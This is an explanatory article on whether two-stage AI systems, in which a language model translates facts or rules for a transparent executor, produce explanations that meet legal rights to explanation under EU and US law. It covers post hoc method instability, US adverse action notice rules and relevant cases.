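# Would explanations that are faithful by construction satisfy legal rights to explanation of automated decisions?

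## What is a right to an explanation, and when is an explanation faithful?

A right to an explanation is a legal entitlement to learn why an institution made a decision about a person, or how it makes such decisions in general. It matters most when the decision is unwelcome, such as when a bank refuses a loan, an employer rejects an application, or a public office stops a benefit. Legislators wrote the older rules of this kind with loan officers and civil servants in mind. Computers now make or prepare many of the same decisions, often using statistical models that nobody, not even their builders, can read as a list of reasons.

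An institution that uses such a model can try to describe it from the outside, after the decision. Or it can build the system so that a program computes the decision from the stated reasons, which guarantees that those reasons accurately describe the computation. Whether the second design would satisfy the law depends on which of several requirements "explanation" refers to in the law.

A bank that refuses a woman a loan might owe her any of four things. The first is notice that it used an automated system in the decision. The second is a general account of the system's logic, for example that it scores applicants on income, existing debt and payment record. The third is the reasons for her own refusal, such as two missed payments last spring. The fourth is a way to contest the result, usually through a person with the authority to review and change it. The bank can provide any one of these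 without the others. People most easily confuse the general account with the reasons, but an applicant who knows that the bank scores debt still does not know whether she was refused because of her debt. Without the reasons, she will also struggle to contest the refusal.

The main legal sources combine these duties differently. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, require a creditor that refuses credit to send an adverse action notice that gives the principal reasons or tells the applicant of her right to ask for them. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires notice, "meaningful information about the logic involved" and a route to human review where a fully automated decision has legal or similarly significant effects. The EU AI Act gives people a right to a clear explanation of the part that certain high-risk AI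 systems played in a decision about them. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that a new regulation has moved the main compliance deadline for such systems to 2 December 2027. The EU's consumer credit directive lets a borrower ask for human intervention and an explanation when a lender assesses creditworthiness automatically. The EU's platform work directive requires companies such as delivery and ride-hailing apps to explain automated decisions to the people who work through them. Public bodies also have a duty to give reasons, which in many countries is far older than computers. Edwards and Veale (2018), in *Enslaving the Algorithm*, discuss newer French rules that extend this duty to algorithms.

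### The dispute over the GDPR

For several years lawyers disagreed about whether the GDPR contained a right to an explanation. The phrase "to obtain an explanation of the decision" appears in recital 71, which is part of the preamble and is not legally binding. The binding articles on automated decisions mention only information about the logic, significance and consequences of those decisions. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi (2017), in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*, concluded that people had a limited "right to be informed" about a system but no right to the reasons for a particular decision. Selbst and Powles (2018), in *"Meaningful Information" and the Right to Explanation*, replied that a right to meaningful information about the logic "is a right to explanation, whether one uses the phrase or not".

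A third position was that both camps were arguing over the wrong remedy. In *Slave to the Algorithm?*, Edwards and Veale (2017) doubted that an explanation would give people what they wanted. They added in a later article that individual rights in privacy law have tended to overburden the people who hold them.

The Court of Justice of the European Union has since answered the legal question. In February 2025, it held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that the GDPR gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of both the mechanism and its result. The third camp's doubt remains, because a right to an explanation is of little use if the explanation is false.

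### Faithful and merely plausible

An explanation is faithful to the extent that it accurately represents how the model behaved on the particular case. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) takes this definition from the technical literature. An explanation is plausible if the reader finds it convincing. It can have either property and entirely lack the other.

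Suppose a lender writes to a refused applicant that her card balances are too high for her limits. She does use 80% of her limits, and this sounds like something lenders care about. But suppose the model would have refused her even with every card paid off, because her occupation lowered her score. Then the letter is plausible and correct about her finances, but it gives a false reason for the refusal. She spends eight months paying down the cards, applies again and is refused again. The letter offered her no real recourse, meaning the ability to get a different decision by changing something the explanation names.

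Faithful explanations can also look wrong. In *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) simulated loan applicants and compared one of them with a broad group who had just passed. In that comparison, his credit history of more than 24 years counted against him. The result was correct because they had deliberately built the simulation so that, among heavy card users, people with shorter histories carried less risk. A lender might well be tempted to replace such a reason with a more conventional one in its letter to the applicant.

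An explanation is faithful if it gives the actual reasons for a decision, even if those reasons rest on false information. If a credit bureau confuses two people with the same name, and a lender refuses one of them credit because of the other's default, a letter that gives "a default in 2024" as the reason is faithful even though that default isn't the applicant's.

Shanklin and colleagues argue that both the text and the purposes of US credit law require faithful reasons. But researchers measure faithfulness in several ways, which can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

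### Explaining a model after the fact

Most institutions that want to explain an unreadable model use post hoc explanations: a separate method probes or approximates the model once it has produced its decision. Feature attribution is one common kind, and it assigns each input a share of the result. SHAP, a widely used attribution method, borrows a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a cooperative game among the players. Here the players are the inputs (income, debts, missed payments) and the proceeds are the model's score. The calculation starts with all the applicant's inputs hidden, reveals them one at a time and records how far each one moves the score. Since the movement can depend on which inputs came earlier, the calculation averages over every possible order. With d inputs, the share of input i is

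φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where S runs over all the sets of inputs that leave out i, and v(S) is the model's average score when the inputs in S keep the applicant's values and values from other people fill in the rest.

Correct calculations can give different main reasons for the same score, depending on who those other people are. In an invented example, a model adds one risk point for each percent of the card limit in use and 20 points for each late payment. An applicant who uses 60% of her limit and has paid late once scores 80. Compared with people who use 55% on average and have never paid late, she scores 25 points higher, with 5 points from card use and 20 from the late payment, so the late payment is the main reason. Compared with people who have all paid late once and use 25% on average, she scores 35 points higher, all from card use.

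With d inputs, an exact calculation needs 2^(d−1) sets for each one. That is more than half a million sets per input when there are 20 inputs, so the software usually works from a random sample.

LIME, another popular method, fits a simple stand-in for the model, known as a local surrogate. The software makes many slightly altered copies of the applicant's record, collects the real model's output for each, and fits a straight-line formula to the results. It gives more weight to copies closer to the original, and someone has to choose how close a copy must be to count heavily. The slopes of the formula serve as the reasons for the decision.

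A counterfactual explanation describes a change in the facts that would have led to a different decision. For example, the bank would have approved the loan if the applicant had earned €4,000 more. To find such an explanation, the software searches for the smallest change to the applicant's record that would make the model approve the loan. Someone has to define "smallest", because the data don't determine how many euros of income equal a year of employment.

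### Why these methods serve badly in a dispute

An engineer looking for a bug can tolerate all these choices, and may even learn something by trying several methods. A refused applicant is in a different position, because the bank chooses the method and produces the explanation, knowing that the applicant may use it against the bank. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) base their argument in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* on this difference.

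Their experiments showed how much freedom this leaves. They applied four explanation methods to one prediction by a model with 12 inputs. One version of SHAP attributed a large share of the prediction to the first input, while a method based on counterfactuals ranked the ninth highest. In a standard dataset of German loan applicants, they found more than 100 counterfactuals for each person. Keeping the method fixed did not remove this freedom, because the bank also chooses the model. Two medical models agreed on 94% of their predictions, but SHAP explained their predictions differently for a patient on whom they agreed. For a typical loan applicant, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for one credit model also worked for a second model that had reached the same decision.

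Bordt and colleagues went further, concluding that a complicated model's decision generally has no unique true reason. An examiner can still rule out some bad explanations, for example by changing the factor the bank named and checking whether the decision changes. But when two explanations pass such checks, nothing establishes one of them as the right one. Bordt and colleagues add that an examiner who can query the model would do better to ignore the bank's explanation and test the model directly. An individual applicant can rarely query the model.

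SHAP can give different explanations of the same credit decision each time it is run, so a lender that disliked the first explanation could run it again. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, ran SHAP five times on the same trained models and the same people, drawing a new set of 100 comparison records each time. With a neural network and a dataset of 45,000 borrowers, the leading factor differed in 42.9% of the comparisons between two runs, or 32.0% with a better sampling technique. These were among their worst results; on two small datasets, the usual leading factor ranked first about 96% of the time. Explanations could be unstable even when the model's predictions were confident. Condensing the comparison records into a few clusters made the explanations much more stable, but they often differed from those produced with the full set of records.

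Random variation is a smaller worry than the choice of comparison group, because a lender could average it out over many runs. Sudjianto and Burakov took simulated applicants whom a model had declined and explained each refusal twice, first by comparison with a broad sample of applicants who had narrowly passed, then with only those narrow passers whom the model treated as most similar to the declined applicant. Changing the comparison group changed the leading reason for 32% of the declined applicants. In the most pronounced case, against the broad sample, late payments accounted for 1.87 units of a 1.76-unit score gap, partly offset by other factors, and card borrowing for a slightly negative amount. Against the more similar group, card borrowing became the leading reason at 1.14 units, and late payments fell to 0.61. Errors in the model mattered far less. When Sudjianto and Burakov replaced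 the model with the true risk formula behind the simulation, the leading reason stayed the same for 93.2% of applicants. The official commentary on Regulation B describes more than one comparison group among the methods for selecting reasons, so a lender can make this choice openly.

Some lenders might give explanations that hide how their models make decisions. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) describes how a provider with several valid counterfactuals can pick the one that suits it. It also cites earlier work in which a model discriminated against real people but SHAP and LIME did not reveal it. Both methods test the model on artificial records, many of them unlike any real person, so a designer can hide the discrimination by making the model produce unbiased outputs for those records. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence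 (AI)* (2026) attributes this weakness to the explainer having access only to inputs and outputs, which lets it approximate what happens in between but not observe it directly.

A more encouraging result comes from *Explainable Adaptive Zero Trust Framework for AWS with Adversarial Robustness Evaluation* (2026), a study of a system for flagging suspicious activity in cloud accounts. SHAP and LIME agreed on the top three factors in 91.4% of 500 cases, and the disagreements clustered where two factors had nearly equal weight. That fits the credit results, where small fluctuations reorder factors of similar size, and it suggests that a refusal with one overwhelming cause will usually get a stable explanation. But two approximations can agree without either being faithful. None of these experiments found a lender picking the reasons it preferred to give, though they show that a lender could do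 so and that the applicant would be unlikely to notice.

This is why faithfulness by construction is appealing. A table that awards points for income and subtracts them for missed payments needs no separate explainer, and anyone can check the result by adding up the points. Bordt and colleagues expected that much of their criticism would not apply to such models, but they wanted research to confirm this. Language models have since widened the range of cases that a program like this table could handle, because they can turn documents into the formal facts it needs. In Faithful Chain-of-Thought, a method from 2023, a language model translates the problem into a formal language and a conventional solver computes the answer.

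The lender still has some freedom over which reasons to give. The invented scoring model with its two kinds of points was completely transparent, but its main reason still changed with the comparison group, which matters wherever a notice has room for only a few reasons. The facts entered into a transparent model can also be wrong. If a payslip shows €2,700 and the language model records €2,100, an applicant who recomputes the points from the recorded figure will get the same refusal.

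## How does a two-stage system work, and what does its guarantee cover?

A two-stage system divides a decision between a translator and an executor. The translator, usually a language model, turns documents or legal text into facts or rules in a formal language. The executor is a transparent program, solver or points table that computes the decision from this formal record. A mistranslation is a formal record that does not match the source documents or the law, as with the misread payslip. The executor cannot detect a mistranslation because it receives only the formal record.

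### Faithful Chain-of-Thought

In chain-of-thought prompting, a language model writes out its reasoning before its answer, but the answer need not follow from the reasoning. An influential early two-stage design grew out of this problem. *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a man who has 13 Lego sets, sells some for $15 each, buys eight video games for $20 each and has $5 left. Asked how many sets he still had, the model calculated a total of $200 and then answered "0". Nothing in its reasoning led to 0, and the right answer is two.

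In this two-stage method, a language model writes out the reasoning, and a separate program, rather than the model, produces the answer. Suppose a user asks how many cars are in a car park that held 3 before 2 more arrived. The language model, which has seen a few worked examples, writes a chain that alternates plain-language comments with lines of code. The comments break the question into smaller ones, mark which of these depend on earlier answers, and quote the words that support each step. The code sets one variable to 3 and another to 2, and defines the total as their sum. A Python interpreter then runs the code and returns 5.

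The formal language depends on the task. When a user asks a kitchen robot to throw away a spilled coke and bring something to clean with, the model writes only the goal: the coke in the trash and a sponge with the user. A planning program then works out the actions. For the question "Would a pear sink in water?", the model writes in Datalog, a logic programming language. It records a density of 0.6 grams per cubic centimetre for the pear and 1 for water and adds the rule that denser things sink, and the Datalog interpreter returns "no". The model supplied the densities and the rule from memory, and the interpreter would have processed them just as reliably if they had been wrong.

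With an OpenAI model of the time, the method beat ordinary chain-of-thought on nine of ten sets of test problems. Accuracy rose from 63.1% to 72.1% on school mathematics and from 40.8% to 58.9% on puzzles about family relationships. It fell from 73.2% to 63.0% on StrategyQA, where the difficulty often lies in recalling the right facts. When Lyu and colleagues removed the solver and let the model state the answer, accuracy on the mathematics problems dropped by 50.8 points. In a later post on their blog, DebugML, the team reported that with GPT-4, the method scored 95.0% on the mathematics problems but only 54.0% on StrategyQA.

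These figures are out of date, because newer models calculate far better unaided. *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025) tested models on 100 invented tax cases, giving them the relevant statutes. In some runs the models worked out the tax due themselves, and in others they wrote a logic program to compute it. Writing a program raised OpenAI's o3 from 56 correct answers to 75, but lowered GPT-5 from 76 to 53. Much of GPT-5's loss came from 34 programs that did not run properly and gave no answer. Its wrong answers fell from 24 to 13, which may matter more to an office that can pass unanswered cases to a person. Still, accuracy is no longer the obvious reason to build a system this way, and the attraction for an institution that owes people explanations is the formal record.

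### What the guarantee covers

Let x be everything in a person's file, T the translator and g the executor. Then

z = T(x)
decision = g(z)

where z is the formal record. The file can affect the decision only through z. Two applicants with identical records therefore get identical decisions, whatever else their files contain. Anyone who has g and z can repeat the calculation, or change one entry in z and compute exactly what the decision would have been. Given g, the record z explains the decision completely.

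But z does not show why T produced it. One translator might record a job as "temporary" because the contract has an end date, and another because the applicant has a foreign surname. Both would pass the same record to the executor, and both applicants would receive the same explanation. Lyu and colleagues acknowledged in their conclusion that the translation stage "is still opaque" and left open whether anyone could make it more faithful.

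The guarantee also doesn't ensure that z is correct. Let z* be the record that a correct reading of the file would give. The executor computes g(z) whether or not z equals z*. Some mistranslations change the decision, while others are harmless because g(z) and g(z*) are the same, as when a misread income is still far below the limit.

*Logic-LM* (2023), a related system from the same year, describes its reasoning as faithful "as long as the problem formulation is correct". This condition makes sense if "faithful" means faithful to the original problem, but it is unnecessary if an explanation only has to give the actual reasons for the decision, whether or not they are true. A vendor and a regulator could easily use the word in these two senses without noticing.

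Few applicants can read Datalog, so they need the record rewritten as a letter. *Logic-LM* does this in a final step, using either fixed rules or a language model. The guarantee still holds if a template copies the figures from z into a standard sentence, but not if a language model paraphrases the record, since the paraphrase can misreport it. The guarantee also does not cover the comments in *Faithful Chain-of-Thought*, which may be all that a user reads. In the main experiments, nothing forced the comments to match the code beside them, and removing them made little difference to accuracy on three of the four datasets tested.

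### A faithful refusal based on a false fact

For example, a benefit might have an income limit of €2,000 a month and rules that do not count loans as income. An applicant earns €1,600. Her bank statement also shows €500 from her brother, which was a loan. The translator records the €500 as income, so the executor refuses her application.

| | Record the translator wrote (z) | Correct record (z*) |
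|---|---|---|
| Wages | €1,600 | €1,600 |
| Other income | €500 | €0 |
| Loans | €0 | €500 |
| Income the executor computes | €2,100 | €1,600 |
| Decision | Refuse | Grant |

Her notice reads "income 2,100 exceeds 2,000". This explanation is faithful to what the executor did, because it compared those two numbers and refused her for that reason alone. But her income is actually €1,600, and she is entitled to the benefit.

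The executor can also give an exact counterfactual explanation, that she would have qualified with €100 less in income. If she believed it, she might cut her working hours and lose €100 a month in wages to get something she was already owed. It would help her more to know what would have made the translator record the transfer as a loan. The word "loan" in the payment reference might have been enough, or she might have needed a signed agreement. The only way to find out is to compute g(T(x′)), where x′ is the altered file, by running the translator again. With a language model, the result can be hard to predict.

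The example is invented, but Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026) reports that people in the US can already be removed from aid programs they qualify for because of a slight discrepancy between the incomes given on different applications.

### Translating the rules once

In the income example, the language model translated the facts of a case. It can instead translate the legal text into rules, once. If r is the rules and f is the facts, the decision is g(r, f). When the model supplies r, f comes from a form or a clerk, and when the model supplies f, people have written r.

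The same woman could receive the same notice from a system that translates the rules. A clerk might correctly enter her €500 as a loan, while the translated rule counts all money received and omits the exception for loans. This mistake would affect every applicant who had borrowed money, but it would be in one text, which a lawyer could read and correct before the first application arrived. Errors in translated facts are scattered across individual files, and finding them means comparing each record with its source documents.

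In 1986 Marek Sergot, Robert Kowalski and colleagues published a version of the British Nationality Act that they had written by hand as a logic program. *Confidently Wrong* (Simpson, Kozak and Doake, 2026) describes a successor in which a language model drafts the rules and cites the source passage for each one. Subject experts write test cases that the rules must pass before anyone uses them, and a solver applies the approved rules. Aethis, the company behind the system, is running a pilot in UK immigration, where the system prepares eligibility assessments and solicitors review them and make the decisions.

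Simpson and colleagues were mainly concerned with exceptions to exceptions. In one test, an invented law requires spacecraft crew to have 500 flight hours and a licence (A). People aged 60 or over are exempt (B), unless the mission is orbital (C), and anyone with 1,000 hours is exempt regardless (D). The system turns this into a single formula:

requirement met = A ∨ (B ∧ ¬C) ∨ D

where ∨ means "or", ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not". A 59-year-old with 1,000 hours and no licence passes because of D. In March 2026 Claude Opus 4.6, reading the law directly, rejected this person on all three attempts. By April most of its failures on this law had disappeared, although the model's name and version had not changed. That is an argument for a stored program even when a language model is just as accurate. Two people who apply a month apart should face the same rules, and a stored program changes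 only when someone changes it.

The company's system gave the expected answer in all 225 test cases. Simpson and colleagues supplied it with reference rules for this test, so the perfect score shows that the executor works but provides no evidence about translating legal text into rules. They explicitly separate that step from finding the right text and executing the rules, and claim a guarantee only for execution.

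Tax forms provide better evidence about translation. In *Law and Order* (Han, Takashima and Wei, 2026), a language model writes a program for each form, software checks the program's cells against returns that people prepared, and the system repairs the parts that fail. The system got every cell right on 51 returns that it had not used during development, while the best language model on its own reached 66%. So translating rules can become very reliable, at least when the law is already divided into numbered cells and correct answers exist for comparison. A rule that depends on whether someone has "good cause" for leaving a job meets neither condition.

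Work on ordinary statutes is at an earlier stage. *From Legal Text to Executable Decision Models* (2026) compares ways of preparing a Dutch planning law for a language model, such as labeling who must do what to whom or specifying the program's inputs and outputs in advance. Experts had already built decision models of that law by hand. *Closing the Loop* (2026) proposes translating statutes into an extension of Catala, a programming language designed for law. It calls the translation "a stochastic map", meaning the same provision can produce different programs on different runs. Digital Government Hub's *AI-Powered Rules as Code* describes experiments from 2024 and early 2025 with US rules on food aid and Medicaid, the health program for people with low incomes. Language models could help draft code, but people had to check and correct anything with complex logic.

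Governments could also publish the code themselves. The OECD's *Consultation on the digital provision of law* (2026) proposes official, executable versions of laws that every authority could share, while the written law would remain the binding text. It also proposes keeping the parts that call for judgment or discretion clearly identified, so that nobody silently converts them into fixed rules. In the income example, this might mean marking "is this transfer a loan?" as a question for a person to answer.

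### Translating the facts of every case

Germany's child benefit office has used this second design since 2019. A child's benefit can continue after school if the child goes to university, so families upload a certificate of enrolment. The Bundesagentur für Arbeit's *Weisung 201906007 vom 20.06.2019* (2019), an internal directive of the federal employment agency, sets out the steps. Text recognition software extracts the words from the certificate. A model then checks whether the document is a certificate of enrolment from a known German institution, whether the name matches the child's and whether it covers a current period. It also looks for special cases such as a semester of leave or part-time study. A rule-based program combines these findings with the family's online answers and data already on file, and tests them against the legal requirements.

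If the program finds no obstacle, it drafts a proposed decision that shows the suggested changes next to the stored data. Otherwise it sends the clerk a note with its findings. The clerk decides in either case and can change or discard the proposal. The directive also asks staff to report misread certificates by email so that the agency can improve the software. In January 2026 the Bundesagentur für Arbeit (2026) still listed this system among its most important uses of AI. By then the agency also had a similar system for vocational training certificates and was using AI to extract information from employment contracts for an allowance paid to people who move from benefits into work.

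In Michigan, software scans documents such as pay stubs and enters their contents into the state's system for food aid. According to the Daily Press' *Michigan's use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026), the state has used such software for several years and has more recently added an AI tool that helps staff review cases. Eligibility staff remain responsible for every decision. Route Fifty's version of the article (2026) links the financial pressure on states to a new federal law, which makes them pay part of the cost of food aid according to how often they get eligibility and payments wrong. A tool that only copies figures from a pay stub can misread a digit, but a language model that fills in the "other income" field makes a legal classification each time, such as whether a transfer from a brother counts as income.

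A lender could use a language model to supply the inputs to a scorecard, such as a points table like the one used by the German credit bureau SCHUFA. The model would read an applicant's bank statements and record, say, monthly income, rent and the number of returned payments, and the table would assign points for each. The applicant could check the addition, but the table would not show her why the model had counted a disputed direct debit as a returned payment.

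*Towards Trustworthy Legal AI through LLM Agents and Formal Reasoning* (2025) tests the two-stage design on Chinese criminal law. Two language-model agents with different roles independently extract the facts from an account of a case, and a solver applies the statutes to them. These facts can affect the sentence; for some drugs, the weight in grams determines the sentencing band. Using two agents can expose disagreements about the facts, though both could make the same mistake. Jurayj and colleagues also tested the two-stage design on their tax cases. They gave the models hand-translated statutes and five similar worked cases, leaving only the facts to translate. This improved performance considerably, and ordinary chat models then did better than models built for long reasoning.

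Some products translate both rules and facts. Amazon Web Services sells one that checks text written by language models, such as a chatbot's answer about a mortgage application. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* explains that the service turns a policy document into logical rules once, and language models then translate each new text into the variables those rules use. AWS warns that the statement "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note" might pass as valid if the policy has no variable for whether a note is fake. The service also scores its confidence in each translation from 0 to 1, according to AWS's *Validate your Automated Reasoning policy test results*. Because the score concerns how well the system has interpreted the words, even a perfect score would not make up for the missing variable. Likewise, if a benefit system's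 formal language has no field for loans, even a translator that interprets the bank statement perfectly cannot record the €500 correctly.

*A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla, 2025) uses a similar method to check an agency's explanations. A language model encodes the rules of CalFresh, California's food aid program. For each case, the system encodes the agency's stated reasons and the facts, and a solver tests whether they are consistent with the rules. If they conflict, the solver identifies the provisions involved. A conflict means that the explanation fails to justify the decision under the law, though the decision itself may still be right. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla took their 50 cases from published appeal rulings, which included the claimants' side. With only the agency's record, such a check would approve the notice "income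 2,100 exceeds 2,000". It could find the error only if the input also included the fact that the €500 was a loan.

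## What reasons must US lenders give for refusing credit?

Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1974 to stop lenders from discriminating, and in 1976 it amended the act to make them explain their refusals. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, quoted the Senate's rationale for the amendment in *Fischl v. General Motors Acceptance Corporation* (1983). The Senate expected that lenders who had to give reasons would be less likely to discriminate, and that applicants would learn where they had fallen short. If a lender had relied on wrong or incomplete information, the reasons would also give the applicant "a chance to rectify the mistake".

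The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the main federal regulator of consumer lending, sets out the details in Regulation B, which it publishes with an official commentary. The CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications* requires a lender to tell an applicant its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If the lender's adverse action notice only tells her that she can ask for the reasons, she has 60 days to ask, and the lender then has 30 days to answer. The notice must be in writing, unless the lender received no more than 150 applications in the previous year. The same duty applies when a lender closes someone's account, worsens an individual customer's terms or refuses to raise a credit limit. But a business with revenue above $1 million gets written reasons only if it asks for them in writing.

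### Accurate, specific and short

US lenders must give specific reasons for refusing credit, including the principal ones. *Comment for 1002.9*, the CFPB's official commentary, also requires the reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender that uses a scoring system can name only factors that the system scored, and it must include every factor that was a principal reason, even if the applicant won't see what that factor has to do with repaying a loan.

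The commentary is much stricter about accuracy than about detail. A lender does not have to describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. Lenders do not have to give a fixed number of reasons, but the CFPB considers more than four unlikely to help. The examples below come from the regulation, the commentary and the notes to the sample notices.

| Reason in the notice | Situation | Is it enough? |
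|---|---|---|
| Failed to reach our qualifying score | Any | No |
| Our internal standards or policies | Any | No |
| Length of residence | It was a principal reason | Yes |
| Age of automobile | It was a principal reason | Yes, even if the applicant can't see the connection |
| Insufficient credit references | The lender counts only references from banks | No, it should say "insufficient bank references" |
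| Application incomplete | The lender had enough information to decide, and refused for another reason | No |
| We used your credit report | The report showed overdue debts | No, it must name the overdue debts |

US law requires a faithful explanation but not a counterfactual one, so a lawful notice can leave an applicant with little idea of how to obtain a different decision. If the notice gives "length of residence" as a reason, she knows which fact hurt her but not whether she needed six more months at her address or six more years.

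The commentary also covers decisions with more than one stage. If a scoring system rejects the applicant, the reasons must come from the factors it scored. If she passes the scoring stage and a loan officer then turns her down, the reasons must come from the officer's review, even if the system had scored the same factors. If her score falls in a gray band between passing and failing, and the officer turns her down after a review, the reasons must come from both stages. A lender that refuses applicants automatically because of a single fact, such as a bankruptcy, must name that fact. The CFPB wrote these rules for stages that judge the applicant, so they don't neatly fit a translator that only prepares the facts.

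The commentary describes two methods for choosing the principal reasons in a scoring system, and accepts any other that gives substantially similar results. Both methods compare the applicant's points on each factor with an average and select the factors with the largest shortfalls. The first uses the average for applicants whose total score was at or slightly above the passing minimum, and the second uses the average for all applicants. In an invented example, an applicant scores 12 points for her payment record and 15 for her card use. Applicants who just passed averaged 30 and 25, so under the first method she falls short by 18 points on payment record and 10 on card use. All applicants averaged 20 and 28, so under the second she falls short by 8 on payment record and 13 on card use, and the lender could lawfully put either factor first.

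### The sample notices

Lenders can write their own notices or use the samples in the CFPB's *Appendix C to Part 1002*. The best-known sample, Form C-1, is a checklist of 23 reasons, plus a box for "other". The reasons are short, such as "Length of employment", "Unable to verify income" and "Excessive obligations in relation to income". A sample letter for lenders with scoring systems gives "Type of occupation" as one of its reasons.

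A lender that uses these forms properly satisfies the requirement to state reasons. If the true reason is not on the list, the lender must add it or write it beside "other", not tick the closest one. This puts most of the legal risk on lenders that use unusual data, because a checklist of income, employment and debts has no box for the kind of shop where an applicant uses a card.

### The key factors behind a credit score

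A second law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, applies when the lender has used information from a credit bureau. The lender must identify the bureau, and if it used a credit score, it must disclose the score and the key factors that lowered it. The lender usually lists up to four factors, or five if one is the number of recent inquiries about the applicant. The statute requires them to be listed in order of their effect on the score, as the CFPB (2024) noted in a circular it has since withdrawn. The Act also applies to employers, landlords, insurers and anyone else who acts on a credit report.

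The principal reasons for refusing credit can differ from the key factors that explain an applicant's credit score. Suppose an applicant's score is 640, mainly because of high card balances, but the lender refuses her because her income is too low for the loan. A notice that lists only the card balances explains the score accurately but omits the reason for the refusal. The commentary therefore states that disclosing the key factors does not satisfy the Equal Credit Opportunity Act.

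The sample notices also tell applicants that they can get a free copy of their credit report and dispute errors with the bureau. This helps when the bureau made the mistake, but the report won't show a lender's error in reading a payslip, because that error was never in the bureau's file.

### What the courts have required

In September 1980 Terry Fischl applied for $12,000 to buy a BMW. He earned about $4,000 a month from two sales jobs and had a good payment record. The finance company, General Motors Acceptance Corporation (GMAC), turned him down because his credit history was short and he had never kept up payments as large as those on the car. He was paying $564.80 a month on a mortgage, but GMAC's system ignored debts secured on property. GMAC's form letter gave one reason, "credit references are insufficient". In the section on outside information, GMAC marked "disclosure inapplicable",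 although it had obtained a credit report. The report wrongly listed one of his current jobs as a past job and a store account in good standing as only an inquiry.

The trial court ruled for GMAC, partly because the official checklist at the time contained almost the same phrase. The Fifth Circuit reversed. It thought the checklist's "insufficient credit references" suggested too few references, while GMAC's wording suggested that something was wrong with them. Even if the two phrases meant the same, Fischl could not tell from the letter what standard he had failed to meet, so he could not improve his application or correct a mistake. A GMAC employee had admitted at trial that "many things" could come under the phrase. GMAC had given Fischl better reasons when he telephoned, but the court held that this did not make the letter adequate.

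The decision seems to conflict with a rule the court itself quoted, that lenders need not explain how or why a factor mattered. The two are consistent if the letter's fault was that it failed to identify the factor at all. On that reading, "length of credit history" might have been enough, though it would not have told Fischl how long a history he needed. The current checklist avoids his problem by listing "Insufficient number of credit references provided" and "Unacceptable type of credit references provided" separately. A 1979 consent judgment in a US Justice Department case against the retailer Montgomery Ward had already barred the company from citing insufficient references without saying how they were insufficient.

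Fischl also won his claim about the credit report. The trial court had reasoned that the report contained nothing bad about him and that GMAC had refused him for what was missing from it. The appeals court held that the duty to disclose the report applies whether or not its contents are negative. It sent the case back to the trial court to consider damages, which under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act can cover humiliation and mental anguish as well as lost money.

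A person made the credit decision in Fischl's case, but the opinion quotes the regulator of the time as applying the same disclosure rules to human judgment and to scoring systems. The court's reasoning does not depend on whether a person or a scoring system weighed the factors.

### How notices go wrong in automated lending

A Massachusetts settlement shows how a lender can send false reasons without trying to deceive anyone. In July 2025 the state Attorney General's Office announced an agreement with Earnest Operations, a student loan company, in *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025). Earnest paid $2.5 million but denied the allegations, and no court ruled on them.

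The agreement, the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, describes how Earnest produced the reasons it gave for refusing loans. When employees refused a loan by hand, they chose one to three reasons from a drop-down menu. The company's models used information about education, including the rank of the applicant's school, the type of degree and the average loan default rate at the institution. Various versions of the menu left out some of these factors. If the real reason was missing, employees picked another. Earnest later used a model to generate the reasons, but it sometimes failed to produce a specific one. An employee then had to work out the lending model's reason "without insight as to why the model declined the application".

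According to the Attorney General, Earnest's model for refinancing student loans started as a scorecard, with variables and weights that people had chosen. A scorecard is about as transparent as a lending model can be. If the allegations are right, that transparency did not guarantee accurate notices, because the menu was separate software and nobody had kept it consistent with the model. The same could happen with an executor if its reasons pass through a fixed list before they reach the applicant.

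The agreement requires Earnest to document its algorithmic decisions and keep the documentation for four years. For each application, it must also keep accessible data on the inputs, the model's prediction and how the company used that prediction. An examiner could compare these records with the notices. The National Law Review reports that Earnest must also test its lending annually for discrimination and stop using certain variables.

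The Attorney General brought these claims under the state's consumer protection law, treating violations of the federal credit rules as unfair and deceptive practices. This let Massachusetts enforce the notice requirements without the CFPB.

### The circulars and their withdrawal

The CFPB addressed machine learning in two circulars. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) considered lenders who can't identify the reasons for a refusal because their algorithms are too complex. It concluded that the law does not permit lenders to use an algorithm that prevents them from giving specific and accurate reasons, and that a lender's failure to understand its own methods is no defense. A footnote added that post hoc explanations only approximate a model, so a lender using them must be able to check that the approximation is accurate, which "may not be possible with less interpretable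 models".

Circular 2023-03, released in September 2023, addressed vague reasons. If an algorithm refuses someone because of her profession, the CFPB wrote, a notice that gives "insufficient projected income" would probably break the law, even if the lender saw the profession as a sign of future earnings. If a lender cuts a customer's limit because of where she shops, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague, and the lender would likely have to give details such as the type of shop, its location or the goods. In a similar real case in 2008, the Federal Trade Commission accused the lender CompuCredit of limiting credit lines partly because customers had shopped at places such as pawn shops and night clubs.

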